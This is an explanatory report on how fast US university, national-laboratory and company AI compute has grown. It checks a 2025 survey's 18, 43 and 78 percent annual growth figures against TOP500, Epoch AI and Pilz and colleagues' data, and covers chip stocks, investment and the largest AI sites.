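# How fast university, national and company compute is growing, and what that means for access to AI research

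## What is being counted, and how is growth measured?

Universities, governments and companies all run large computers for artificial intelligence. *Compute* means both the capacity of these machines to do calculations and the number of calculations a particular task uses. A research group's compute limits how large a model it can train from scratch and how many versions it can try, and determines how long it waits for each answer. In 2019 the most powerful machines suited to this work were in government laboratories, but companies have since built far larger ones.

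*Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-performance computing (HPC) capacity in the United States is growing by about 18 percent a year for university machines, 43 percent for national machines and 78 percent for industry machines. These percentages depend on the unit of measurement, the years compared and which machines are assigned to each group. Small changes in any of these can change the percentages substantially.

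### Training runs, chips and clusters

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the process that sets them. The computer feeds the model a batch of examples, measures the error in the outputs, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with new batches, often for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers. The unit of this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a machine's speed is its FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 FLOP/s and an exaFLOP/s is 10^18.

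Ordinary processors handle varied instructions well, but AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, do far more multiplications at once. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues worked with the research group Epoch AI to compile a dataset of about 500 large AI machines. To decide which processors qualified as AI chips, they looked for circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, very fast memory, and support for the short number formats that AI training uses. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

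One chip is far too slow for a large model, so engineers link many servers into a cluster and split the job among them. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and on a poor network they spend much of their time waiting. Even on good clusters, Pilz and colleagues assume that a large training run achieves about 40 percent of the theoretical speed. The compute of a run is then:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × fraction achieved × seconds

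A thousand H100s running for 30 days at 40 percent utilization perform about 10^24 FLOP. A hundred H100s would need ten months to do the same, and ten would need more than eight years. A small cluster can in principle do any amount of computing, but no research group can wait years for the result.

### Why one machine has several speeds

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number holds about three. Simulations of the climate or of a reactor mostly need 64 bits because they run through many steps, and rounding errors can pile up. AI training tolerates much lower precision because each adjustment to the parameters is only an estimate. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit formats in the late 2010s and have been moving on to 8-bit formats.

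Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory, move faster between memory and processor, and need smaller multiplying circuits. On a machine without special AI hardware, halving the number of bits doubles the peak speed. Fujitsu, which built Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, lists the machine's peak as 537 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, 1,070 at 32, 2,150 at 16, and 4,300 peta-operations a second at 8, an eightfold gain overall.

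AI chips gain much more speed from lower precision, because their designers devote a large part of the silicon to low-precision matrix arithmetic. Eagle, a machine in Microsoft's cloud built from H100s, has a 64-bit peak of 847 petaFLOP/s, and Pilz and colleagues give its 8-bit speed as 29,000, which is 34 times as high. A speed quoted without its precision could therefore be wrong for its intended use by a factor of eight on one machine and 34 on another, so no single correction would work for both.

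To avoid very large numbers, analysts often state a machine's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same AI performance. There is no standard way to calculate this either. Pilz and colleagues mostly take a machine's performance at the lowest precision it supports, down to 8 bits, and divide it by the 8-bit performance of an H100, but their table of record-holding machines uses 16-bit performance for both. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so an older chip that supports nothing lower than 16 bits counts for half as much under the first method as under the second.

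### The TOP500 list

The longest public record of large computers is the TOP500, a ranking of the 500 fastest, published twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by one test, LINPACK, which times the solution of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, with every unknown appearing in every equation. This takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives a speed in FLOP/s. Operators may choose the *n* that suits their machine best. The rules require 64-bit arithmetic throughout and bar programs that solve the equations at lower precision and then refine the answer, or that imitate 64-bit arithmetic in software.

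The rules make scores comparable over three decades, so the scores are useful for measuring growth rates. The rules also make LINPACK a poor measure of AI capacity. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* acknowledges that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance.

The gap between Microsoft's Eagle and Fugaku depends on the numerical precision used. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists Eagle at 561 petaFLOP/s and Fugaku at 442, so Eagle is about a quarter faster by that measure. At 8 bits, Pilz and colleagues put Eagle at 29 exa-operations a second and Fugaku at 4.3. They call this gap almost an order of magnitude, but their figures give a ratio of 6.7. Fugaku's 8-bit figure is also for whole-number arithmetic, while Eagle's is for decimal numbers, so the comparison if anything overstates Fugaku's capacity for training.

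Those 8-bit figures are theoretical peaks, but measured results show the same pattern. HPL-MxP, a companion benchmark to LINPACK, lets machines do most of the solving at low precision and recover full accuracy at the end. Fugaku runs 4.5 times faster on it than on LINPACK, while CHIE-4, which the Japanese company SoftBank built from newer Nvidia chips, runs 24.4 times faster. CHIE-4 therefore scores about 65 percent higher than Fugaku on HPL-MxP, despite having less than a third of its LINPACK score.

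The list's other weakness is that it covers only machines whose operators choose to submit a result, and some large operators do not. China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, according to Tom's Hardware, and resumed only with LineShine, which took first place in June 2026. The national supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois also does not submit results, according to The Next Platform (2025). Cloud companies have little reason to take part because a LINPACK run ties up an expensive machine and its engineers, and publishing the score gives competitors information.

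Eagle is the only machine in the top ten of the TOP500 that belongs to a US cloud company. Elon Musk's company xAI had expanded its Colossus machine to 200,000 chips by March 2025, about fourteen times as many as Eagle has of the same type. Colossus would rank first even if it scored only half as much per chip as Eagle, but it is not in the top ten. A growth rate computed from the TOP500 therefore describes national laboratories fairly well but companies badly.

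### Growth rates and doubling times

Most comparisons of growth use the compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly percentage that would lead from the first value to the last:

growth rate = (end ÷ start)^(1/years) − 1

Suppose a cluster grows from 100 chips to 400 in four years. The ratio is 4, its fourth root is 1.414, and the growth rate is 41.4 percent a year. Dividing the total increase of 300 percent by four years would give 75 percent, which is wrong, because each year's growth builds on the last. The time the cluster takes to double follows from the rate:

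doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + rate)

Here that is 0.693 ÷ 0.347, or two years, as one would expect of something that quadruples in four.

Many papers give growth as a multiple. Growth of 2.5× a year is an increase of 150 percent, not 250, and means doubling about every nine months. These conversions are easy to get wrong. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues convert a doubling time of 1.87 years to growth of 2.35× a year. The correct figure, which they give in their main text, is 1.45×.

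When two sectors' compute grows at different rates, the ratio between them also compounds. If one grows by 20 percent a year and the other by 80 percent, the ratio of the faster to the slower rises by 50 percent a year (1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5). If they start level, the faster sector has 7.6 times as much compute after five years, though the slower sector's compute has also grown 2.5-fold.

The formula uses only the first and last values, which is a weakness because institutions buy computers in large, infrequent purchases. A university that replaces its cluster in the fifth year with one four times as fast can correctly report no growth over the first four years, 300 percent in the fifth, or 32 percent a year over the whole period.

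The measured growth rate of the leading AI machine also depends on the end date. In the record compiled by Pilz and colleagues, the leading machine reached 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits in June 2019 and 2.43 × 10^19 in June 2024, a growth rate of 48 percent a year. Extending the period to March 2025, when Colossus reached 1.98 × 10^20, raises the rate to 102 percent. To reduce this dependence on single machines, Pilz and colleagues fitted a trend line through 57 systems, each among the world's ten fastest when it started up, and got 150 percent. I would trust the fitted line most of the three, but it describes growth in the leading group rather than in the single leading machine.

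### Whose machine is it?

University compute means machines that one or more universities control and run for their own researchers. National compute means government-funded machines used by researchers at many institutions or for the government's own work. Company compute means machines that companies own and either use themselves or rent out.

Shu and colleagues use nearly the same categories. Their university sector consists of shared clusters at roughly the top 50 US research universities. Their national sector covers the Department of Energy's laboratories and centres funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), and their industrial sector covers corporate research machines and the big AI and cloud installations. To be counted, a system has to reach 100 teraFLOP/s (a tenth of a petaFLOP/s) or contain at least 100 GPUs. They don't specify a precision for the first threshold, and at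 16 bits a single H100 reaches about ten times that speed.

Machines that stand on a campus but serve the whole country are hard to classify. By the definitions above, Purdue University's Gautschi is university compute and its Anvil is national. Purdue built Gautschi, which has a peak of about 10 petaFLOP/s, as a campus cluster. The NSF paid for Anvil, which has a peak of 5.3 petaFLOP/s, and researchers anywhere in the United States can apply for time on it. Shu and colleagues define the terms the same way, but their overview of university machines includes Frontera, at the University of Texas at Austin, which the NSF funded for researchers nationwide, and its planned successor, Horizon.

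The four current university flagships in that overview, including Frontera, total about 59 petaFLOP/s, and Horizon's planned speed is about 400 petaFLOP/s. Counting Horizon as a university machine would multiply the university total almost eightfold, even though the capacity that campuses run for their own researchers would not have changed.

Rented time is the opposite case, in which researchers gain compute but their university's total doesn't change. When a university rents a thousand chips from a cloud company for a month, the chips still count as company compute. Shu and colleagues exclude such rentals and count a vendor's machine only if it is on the host's premises. That is reasonable for a census of hardware, but if a university stopped buying clusters and spent the same money on cloud time, its compute would appear to shrink.

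Pilz and colleagues also sort machines by owner, but they group universities and governments as "public". They include only machines with at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's fastest, a threshold that had risen to about 2,000 H100s by March 2025. Texas A&M University's $45 million purchase of 760 chips of the H100's generation would be too small to qualify. Their public trend therefore mostly reflects national machines and is a poor guide to growth at a typical university.

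### Largest machine, total stock and usable share

A sector's largest single machine roughly limits how large its training runs can be, because the chips in a run need fast links to one another. This limit has softened because some companies reportedly now spread a run over several sites. A sector's total stock, the sum of all its machines, determines how many projects can go on at once and how many users a company can serve.

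Colossus, with its 200,000 chips, made up almost a quarter of the 850,000 H100-equivalents that Pilz and colleagues had recorded for the United States in March 2025. But they estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of what exists. The US stock would then be between 4 and 8.5 million H100-equivalents, and Colossus would be 2 to 5 percent of it. 翁 (2026) reported in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that Epoch AI has since estimated the world's stock at more than 15 million. Governments usually build a few large research machines, while the biggest technology companies often build dozens, so comparing each sector's best machine tends to understate the companies' lead.

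Neither quantity measures what one researcher can use. El Capitan, the fastest US machine on the TOP500, belongs to the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so it adds to the national stock but adds little to what a university chemist can apply for. On shared machines, the number of users matters as much as the number of chips. If a campus cluster grows from 400 chips to 800 while its users grow from 200 to 600, the university's stock doubles but the average share falls by a third, from 2 chips per person to 1.3.

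## Where do the figures of 18, 43 and 78 percent a year come from, and do they hold up?

All three figures come from a few sentences in a survey that Shu and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Georgia, posted in June 2025. The survey reviews published material, mostly TOP500 entries, company announcements and universities' web pages, and doesn't mention sending out a questionnaire or collecting purchase records. Most of the text covers other subjects, such as how campuses share machine time and protect sensitive data, and only one short paragraph covers growth from 2020 to 2025.

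There the authors give the university rate more exactly, as 17.8 percent, and the national rate covers only the Department of Energy's leading machines. The formulas for compound growth turn the three rates into five-year factors and doubling times:

| Sector | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 17.8% | 2.3× | 4.2 years |
| National | 43% | 6.0× | 23 months |
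| Company | 78% | 18× | 14 months |

If these rates were right, the ratio of company to university compute would have risen almost eightfold in five years. That result is sensitive to errors in the rates. With a company rate of 55 percent instead of 78, the ratio would have risen only fourfold.

### The national rate

The national rate of 43 percent a year is the only one that a reader can recompute, because Shu and colleagues give a starting and an ending value for it, but it doesn't match their figures. They write that peak speed doubled roughly every 18 months, from 0.20 exaFLOP/s with Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit in 2020 to 1.74 with El Capitan in 2024. That 8.7-fold increase is 72 percent a year over the four years they name, or 54 percent over the full five years from 2020 to 2025. Doubling every 18 months would be 59 percent a year.

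Other calculations do give 43 percent. One uses Frontier, the Oak Ridge machine that succeeded Summit, which the survey credits in one passage with 1.194 exaFLOP/s. Spread over five years, the growth from Summit to Frontier is:

(1.194 ÷ 0.20)^(1/5) − 1 = 0.43

Another calculation keeps El Capitan but starts in 2018, when Summit actually entered the TOP500, so the 8.7-fold increase takes six years. A third divides the natural logarithm of 8.7 by five. This also gives 0.43, but as a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to 54 percent a year. Shu and colleagues don't describe their method, and because all three calculations give the same number, matching it is weak evidence that they used any particular one.

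The endpoints also mix theoretical and measured speeds. Summit's 0.20 exaFLOP/s is a theoretical peak, while El Capitan's 1.74 is its measured LINPACK score. TOP500 lists El Capitan's theoretical peak as 2.75 exaFLOP/s. The table below shows how much these choices matter.

| From Summit (0.20 exaFLOP/s) to | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, measured (1.74) | 2020–2024 | 72% |
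| El Capitan, measured (1.74) | 2020–2025 | 54% |
| El Capitan, measured (1.74) | 2018–2024 | 43% |
| Frontier, measured (1.194) | 2020–2025 | 43% |
| El Capitan, peak (2.75) | 2020–2024 | 92% |
| El Capitan, peak (2.75) | 2018–2024 | 55% |
| El Capitan, measured in June 2026 (1.81) | 2020–2026 | 44% |

The 55 percent figure is probably the fairest of these, because it compares peak with peak and dates each machine from its first appearance on the list. Starting in 2020 makes growth look faster than it was, because it compares a two-year-old machine with a new one.

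Even the 55 percent figure depends on ending the measurement in 2024. El Capitan entered the TOP500 list that November with a score of 1.742 exaFLOP/s, and by June 2026 its listed score had risen only about 4 percent, to 1.809. It was still the fastest US machine in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The national growth rate will keep falling until a faster machine replaces El Capitan.

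All of these rates also describe one machine at a time. Shu and colleagues count the NSF's centres as national compute too, but the growth of the Department of Energy's record holder doesn't show how fast those centres grew.

### The company rate

Shu and colleagues give no starting value or total for companies. They name Nvidia's Eos, at 18.4 exaFLOP/s, and Google's TPU v5p pods, at 4 exaFLOP/s, as examples of what drove the growth, and cite the companies' announcements. The Eos figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and the Google figure is for 16-bit, while the national figures in the paper's preceding sentence are for 64-bit.

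This difference is large enough to reverse the comparison. In the growth paragraph, Eos looks more than ten times as fast as El Capitan. In the survey's table of the world's largest machines, which uses LINPACK, Eos scores 0.121 exaFLOP/s and El Capitan is 14 times faster. El Capitan is also fast at lower precision. In June 2025 TOP500 listed it at a measured 16.7 exaFLOP/s on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, which is close to the advertised 8-bit speed of Eos.

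Mixing precisions can distort a growth rate as well as a ranking. Suppose the 2020 total used 16-bit speeds and the 2025 total used 8-bit speeds. The change of format would double the total even if no company had bought any chips. Over five years, a doubling adds about 15 percent a year, so a true growth rate of 55 percent would come out as 78 percent (1.55 × 1.15 = 1.78). There is no evidence of this, but nobody can rule it out without the starting value.

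The survey does contain enough LINPACK scores for a rough check. Nvidia's Selene, the fastest company machine on the TOP500 at the end of 2020, scored 63.4 petaFLOP/s. Microsoft's Eagle, the fastest in June 2025, scored 561. That is 8.9-fold growth, or 55 percent a year if we treat the period as five years. The national figure for the same period, from Summit to El Capitan, is 54 percent a year.

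The company record grew by 107 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, when Eagle joined the list. It has been flat since then because the operators of larger machines, such as xAI with Colossus, don't submit results. The list therefore doesn't show that companies and national laboratories grew equally fast. The check does show that the survey's 78 percent doesn't follow from the survey's comparable figures and needs other data, which the survey doesn't provide.

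### The university rate

The university rate has the least support of the three. Shu and colleagues cite no source for it and give no starting or ending value. The decimal in "17.8 percent" suggests that they calculated it, but they don't publish the inputs. They set out to cover about 50 universities but give speeds for only about a dozen university machines, almost all of them current.

They also don't explain how their size threshold affected the rate. If they added up all qualifying machines in each year, a cluster that was just below the threshold in 2020 and just above it in 2025 would count as entirely new capacity and push the growth rate up. If they averaged speeds instead, such a cluster would pull the rate down.

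The closest figure to a university total in the survey comes from a list of six machines: HiPerGator AI at the University of Florida, Torch at New York University, Stampede 2 at Texas, Delta at Illinois, Anvil at Purdue and Expanse at the University of California San Diego. Together they provide about 48 petaFLOP/s, and the survey puts the output of campus systems at about 50. Only Stampede 2 and Expanse, which together provide 13 petaFLOP/s, were running by the end of 2020. The total therefore grew from 13 to 48 in five years, or about 30 percent a year.

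The list leaves out Frontera, though the survey elsewhere describes it as the most powerful machine on any US campus. Frontera ran at 23.5 petaFLOP/s throughout the period, and adding it to both the starting and final totals cuts the growth rate to 14 percent. Both estimates are probably too high because they leave out machines that universities shut down after 2020, which would raise the starting total.

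The survey's 17.8 percent is plausible, since it lies between 14 and 30. But Stampede 2, Delta, Anvil and Expanse, like Frontera, are NSF-funded machines for researchers nationwide, so they count as national compute under the survey's definitions. The only university machines left are HiPerGator AI and Torch, and neither existed in 2020. On a strict reading, the growth rate of the listed university compute is undefined because it starts from zero.

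Growth rates differ widely between individual campuses. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which runs Frontera, had the eighth-fastest machine in the world in June 2020. By November 2024 its best machine ranked 52nd, according to TOP500's *Texas Advanced Computing Center/Univ. of Texas*. Its best score did not change in that time, so its growth rate was zero.

By contrast, the performance of Purdue's listed systems rose 45 percent a year, slightly more than the survey's rate for the national laboratories. TOP500's *Purdue University* lists Bell, a campus cluster from 2020, at 1.62 petaFLOP/s and Gautschi AI, from 2024, at 7.26 petaFLOP/s. A sample with several campuses like Purdue would give a very different university rate from one with several like Texas.

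Florida's measured growth also depends on the benchmark. HiPerGator AI scored 17.2 petaFLOP/s on LINPACK when the university launched it in 2021. The current TOP500 entry describes a 2025 machine with Nvidia chips two generations newer, which scores 17.5, a gain of 2 percent. The gain at the low precision that AI training uses must have been much larger.

### Errors in the neighbouring figures

The paragraph after the growth rates contains mistakes that are easier to prove. Shu and colleagues write that no university machine made the top 50 of the June 2025 TOP500, and that the highest was Purdue's Gautschi AI, in 68th place with a measured 10.7 petaFLOP/s. TOP500's *Gautschi AI* puts the machine 185th on that list, with a measured 7.26 petaFLOP/s and a peak of 10.86. Shu and colleagues seem to have mistaken a figure close to the peak for the measured score. Even a measured 10.7 would not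 have ranked 68th, since the hundredth machine scored 16.59.

Gautschi AI wasn't the highest-ranked university machine either, because HiPerGator AI ranked above it, at 94th on the same list. Purdue University announced in *New ranking demonstrates Purdue prominence in AI research supercomputing* that Gautschi had entered the TOP500 in seventh place among US universities. Shu and colleagues repeat that seventh place in an earlier section of the survey but contradict it in this one.

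The Rosen Center for Advanced Computing, which runs Purdue's clusters, reports that Gautschi did rank first among US university machines on the November 2025 HPL-MxP list. That list ranks machines by mixed-precision speed and came out five months after the survey, so the survey can't have been referring to it.

They also write that hyperscale and commercial systems deliver 54 percent of the total performance on the June 2025 list, which can't be right. According to TOP500, all 500 machines together deliver 13.84 exaFLOP/s. In the survey's own table of the 20 largest, 14 belong to governments, universities or public research centres, and these 14 add up to 7.34 exaFLOP/s, or 53 percent of the whole list. Even if companies owned all the other 486 machines, their share would be 47 percent.

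The rest of the text contains smaller errors. The same table gives Switzerland's Alps and Finland's LUMI the same peak as Japan's Fugaku, 537.2 petaFLOP/s, while TOP500 lists 574.8 for Alps and 531.5 for LUMI. Frontier's first LINPACK score is 1.194 exaFLOP/s in one section and 1.10 in another. The success rate for INCITE, the Department of Energy's main competition for time on its largest machines, is 23 percent in one place and about 9 percent in another.

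None of these slips directly affects the three growth rates, but they make it harder to trust an undocumented figure, particularly the university rate, which readers cannot check. Shu and colleagues have not corrected any of them. The paper's submission record shows only one version, dated 23 June 2025, and there appears to be no journal version or published reply.

### Does the order of the sectors hold?

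Companies do seem to have grown faster than the public sector. Epoch AI tracks the total computing power of large AI machines rather than their LINPACK scores, and in its data private clusters grew 2.7-fold a year and public ones 1.8-fold. These figures avoid the two worst problems with the survey's company rate because they come from a published list of machines and don't depend on operators submitting results.

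Epoch AI combines universities and governments into one public group, so its data can't show which grew more slowly. The evidence that universities did is thinner but fairly consistent. Frontera was the fastest machine on a US campus in 2019 and, according to the survey, still was in 2025, while the fastest national machine became 8.7 times as fast. The survey's list of university machines gives growth of 30 percent a year, which is probably too high but still below every national rate in the table above. That comparison is rough because it sets a total against a single fastest machine. Purdue also shows that a university can keep pace for a few years if it buys a large machine at the right time.

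The order is therefore reasonably safe, with company compute growing fastest and university compute slowest, but the rates are not precise enough to compound over several years. For example, the ratio of national to university compute rises 2.6-fold from 2020 to 2025 if national compute grows at the survey's 43 percent a year, but 3.8-fold at the 54 percent implied by the survey's own endpoints for that period.

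## How fast have company and national machines grown, and what drove it?

Pilz and colleagues calculated from the Epoch AI dataset that, between January 2019 and March 2025, the leading company machines for AI became 2.7 times as fast each year, while the leading government and university machines became 1.9 times as fast. These rates equal annual growth of 170% and 90%, roughly double the survey's 78% for companies and 43% for national machines. How reliable they are depends mainly on which machines the dataset includes.

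### What the dataset covers

To find the machines, Pilz and colleagues searched Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", taking 12 days of results at a time. They used a language model to list every machine mentioned in the more than 20,000 pages they found, which produced about 2,500 candidates. They then checked these by hand and added machines from the TOP500 and from Epoch AI's records of well-known AI models.

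The analysis used 470 of the full dataset's 825 entries. The team excluded planned machines, probable duplicates, machines spread over several sites and machines that were too small. For most machines, they estimated performance by multiplying the number of chips by the chip's advertised peak speed. This ignores differences in networks and software, so two machines with the same estimated peak can perform very differently in practice.

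The dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and its coverage varies widely by company. It includes about 43 percent of Meta's H100s and 5 percent of Google's, but none of Apple's or Amazon's. It also includes fewer than 4 percent of Google's TPUs. Governments are much more open about their machines, so the missing capacity mostly belongs to companies. These gaps affect estimates of total capacity more than estimates of how fast the leading machines have grown, because companies that announce anything tend to announce their largest systems.

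The size threshold matters more for the public growth rate. The threshold is 1 percent of the fastest AI machine at the time, so it has risen steeply. In early 2019 the fastest was Summit, with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, so a cluster with about 280 of those chips would have qualified. By March 2025 a cluster needed 2,000 H100s. Most campus clusters are excluded at that size, and the 1.9-fold public rate mainly describes national machines.

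Adding the missing campuses would hardly change the totals. Fifty clusters the size of Texas A&M's would contain 38,000 chips, less than 5 percent of the US capacity in the dataset. But a university's cluster could double in size every year and still be missing from the dataset.

### How certain are the growth rates?

The difference between the sectors is unlikely to be chance. If both were growing at the same rate, a gap this large would turn up only about 2 percent of the time. The exact rates are less certain, particularly the public one, which rests on fewer machines. Compounding over six years makes this uncertainty very large:

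| Leading machines | Growth per year | 90% interval | Growth over six years at that rate | Range over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2.7× | 2.5–2.9× | 390× | 240–590× |
| Government and university | 1.9× | 1.6–2.2× | 47× | 17–110× |

The public rate also depends on the starting date. The fitted trend begins with machines from 2019, so it leaves out Summit, which started up in 2018. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and acknowledge including such machines would probably have lowered the growth they measured in chip numbers.

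Comparing record holders gives a much lower rate. Summit's 16-bit speed was 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s. (A footnote in the paper makes it ten times higher, but that is a misprint: it would contradict the paper's own statement that Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.) El Capitan has 22 percent of the speed that Colossus had in March 2025, or about 4.4 × 10^19. That is 12.6 times Summit's speed after six years:

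12.6^(1/6) − 1 = 0.53

The US national record grew by 53 percent a year at 16 bits and by 55 percent a year in peak performance at 64 bits. Both rates are slightly above the long-run pace of public supercomputing. Benhari and colleagues, whom Pilz and colleagues cite, found that the performance of the fastest machine on the TOP500 grew by 45 percent a year from 1994 to 2023. National laboratories have therefore matched or slightly exceeded their usual growth rate, and the gap opened because company machines started growing much faster.

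Companies' share of the computing performance in the dataset rose from a little under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent. Machines with mixed ownership make up the rest. The ratio of company to public compute rose from about 0.67 to 5.3, an eightfold increase in six years, or 41 percent a year.

The gap between the leading machines grew at almost the same rate (2.7 ÷ 1.9 = 1.42). The gap between the totals should have grown faster, because companies also built many more machines. A likely reason it didn't is that many company machines are missing from the data, in which case the true shift was larger.

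### More chips and faster chips

A machine's peak speed is its number of chips times the speed of each chip. Among the world's leading AI machines, public and private together, the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so peak speed grew about 2.5-fold a year. Similarly, Colossus, the record holder at the end of the period, had 7.2 times as many chips as Summit, the record holder at the start, and each of its chips was 7.9 times as fast at 16 bits.

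Speed per chip rose faster in these machines than in AI chips generally, where 16-bit speed rose about 1.4-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute this to buyers of the largest machines mostly choosing the best chips available. Nvidia's V100 supplied more than 90 percent of the installed performance from 2019 to 2021. The A100 then replaced it as the main source, and by July 2024 the H100 supplied more than half.

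Splitting the growth separately for each sector shows where the gap came from. The comparison is clearest at 8 bits, though that trend starts only in July 2021, when enough machines supported the format:

| Yearly growth of leading machines, 8-bit | Company | Government and university |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| Number of chips | 2.1× | 1.2× |
| Performance per chip | 1.5× | 1.5× |
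| Hardware cost | 2.4× | 1.3× |

Chips improved at the same rate in both sectors. Almost all of the difference in growth came from the number of chips, which more than doubled each year in company machines and rose by about 20 percent a year in public ones. The interval around that estimate runs from a slight fall to a rise of about 50 percent, so public machines may not have gained chips at all. Government laboratories had access to much the same technology as companies but bought far less of it.

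The national laboratories also seem to have paid less than companies for each unit of compute. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion in March 2025, and that of Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines, at $600 million each. On those figures, El Capitan cost about $14,000 per H100-equivalent and Colossus about $35,000. The Colossus figure is an estimate that could be off by a factor of three, but a large difference is plausible. According to one trade-press estimate, Oak Ridge got nearly half off the price of Summit's chips. At company prices, the same budgets would have bought the laboratories even smaller machines.

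### Investment, products and revenue

In 2019 the largest AI machines were scientific instruments that governments paid for from research and defence budgets. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020 and GitHub's programming assistant Copilot in 2021 showed that large models could be sold as products. ChatGPT followed in 2022, and language models soon had hundreds of millions of users. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

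Pilz and colleagues describe a loop that explains the growth since then. Investors pay for a larger machine, and a developer uses it to train a better model. The model brings in more customers and revenue, so investors agree to fund the next machine. Running the model for those customers also takes chips, so a company needs more compute even in a year when it trains no new model.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, went through this cycle unusually fast in 2026. Its annualized revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Its compute spending was expected to double over the same months, from about $3 billion a quarter to $6 billion. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

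Much of that money goes to the owners of machines, who can use it to build more. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus site, by then about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice the estimated cost of the Colossus hardware in March 2025, although the deal covers more chips and the owner must also pay for power and buildings. El Capitan brings in no comparable income, so however useful it is, its successor will depend on what Congress decides to spend.

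The large cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70 percent a year, and in May 2026 their guidance pointed to a similar increase for the year. At the start of 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and Amazon's cloud division planned to spend more than $100 billion. Epoch AI expected the whole industry's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output.

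Compute grows faster than spending because chips also get cheaper for what they do, by roughly 30 percent more performance per dollar each year. Together these give:

1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2

The actual increase was somewhat larger. Epoch AI estimates that the industry installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024.

The loop is an interpretation of events, and nobody has tested it against alternatives. The timing fits, and so does the rise of about 30 percent in the hourly price of renting a chip in early 2026, because rental prices should have fallen if companies had built too much. But chatbots are only one source of demand. Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, much of it for outside customers.

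The loop also has a financial limit. Capital spending now takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. They can't raise it by 70 percent a year for much longer unless AI revenue catches up or they borrow heavily.

### The world's AI chips and their owners

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, three times the total a year earlier. Chips take time to deliver and install, so not all of this compute was running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. El Capitan's roughly 44,000 H100-equivalents were 0.2 percent of the compute sold.

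Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the total compute of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If all of 2026 follows that trend, buyers will add about 33 million H100-equivalents during the year, and the total ever sold will pass 50 million. In the third quarter, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, roughly 45 times the capacity of El Capitan.

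These totals are estimates too. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia reports its revenue from them and has disclosed some shipments. It is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips, for which most of the evidence is indirect.

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, at about a quarter of the world total. The remaining 29 percent includes every other company, among them xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and all of China's technology firms, as well as every government and university, so the public share must be well below 29 percent.

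Companies often use AI compute that they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working stock at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025, or about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the main AI laboratories at Google and Meta together used less than half of the stock. A company's total holdings are therefore a poor measure of what it can put into training new models.

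### The largest sites

Since Colossus started up in 2024, the record for the largest single AI site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI tracks the sites with satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its record holders include:

| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
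| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |

In March 2025 the largest company machine was about 4.5 times as fast as El Capitan, and by May 2026 the largest site was about 17 times as fast. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because the second describes a whole site. A site's buildings can be several kilometres apart, and its owner may divide the chips among several customers or many smaller jobs, so its size is an upper limit on what one job there could use.

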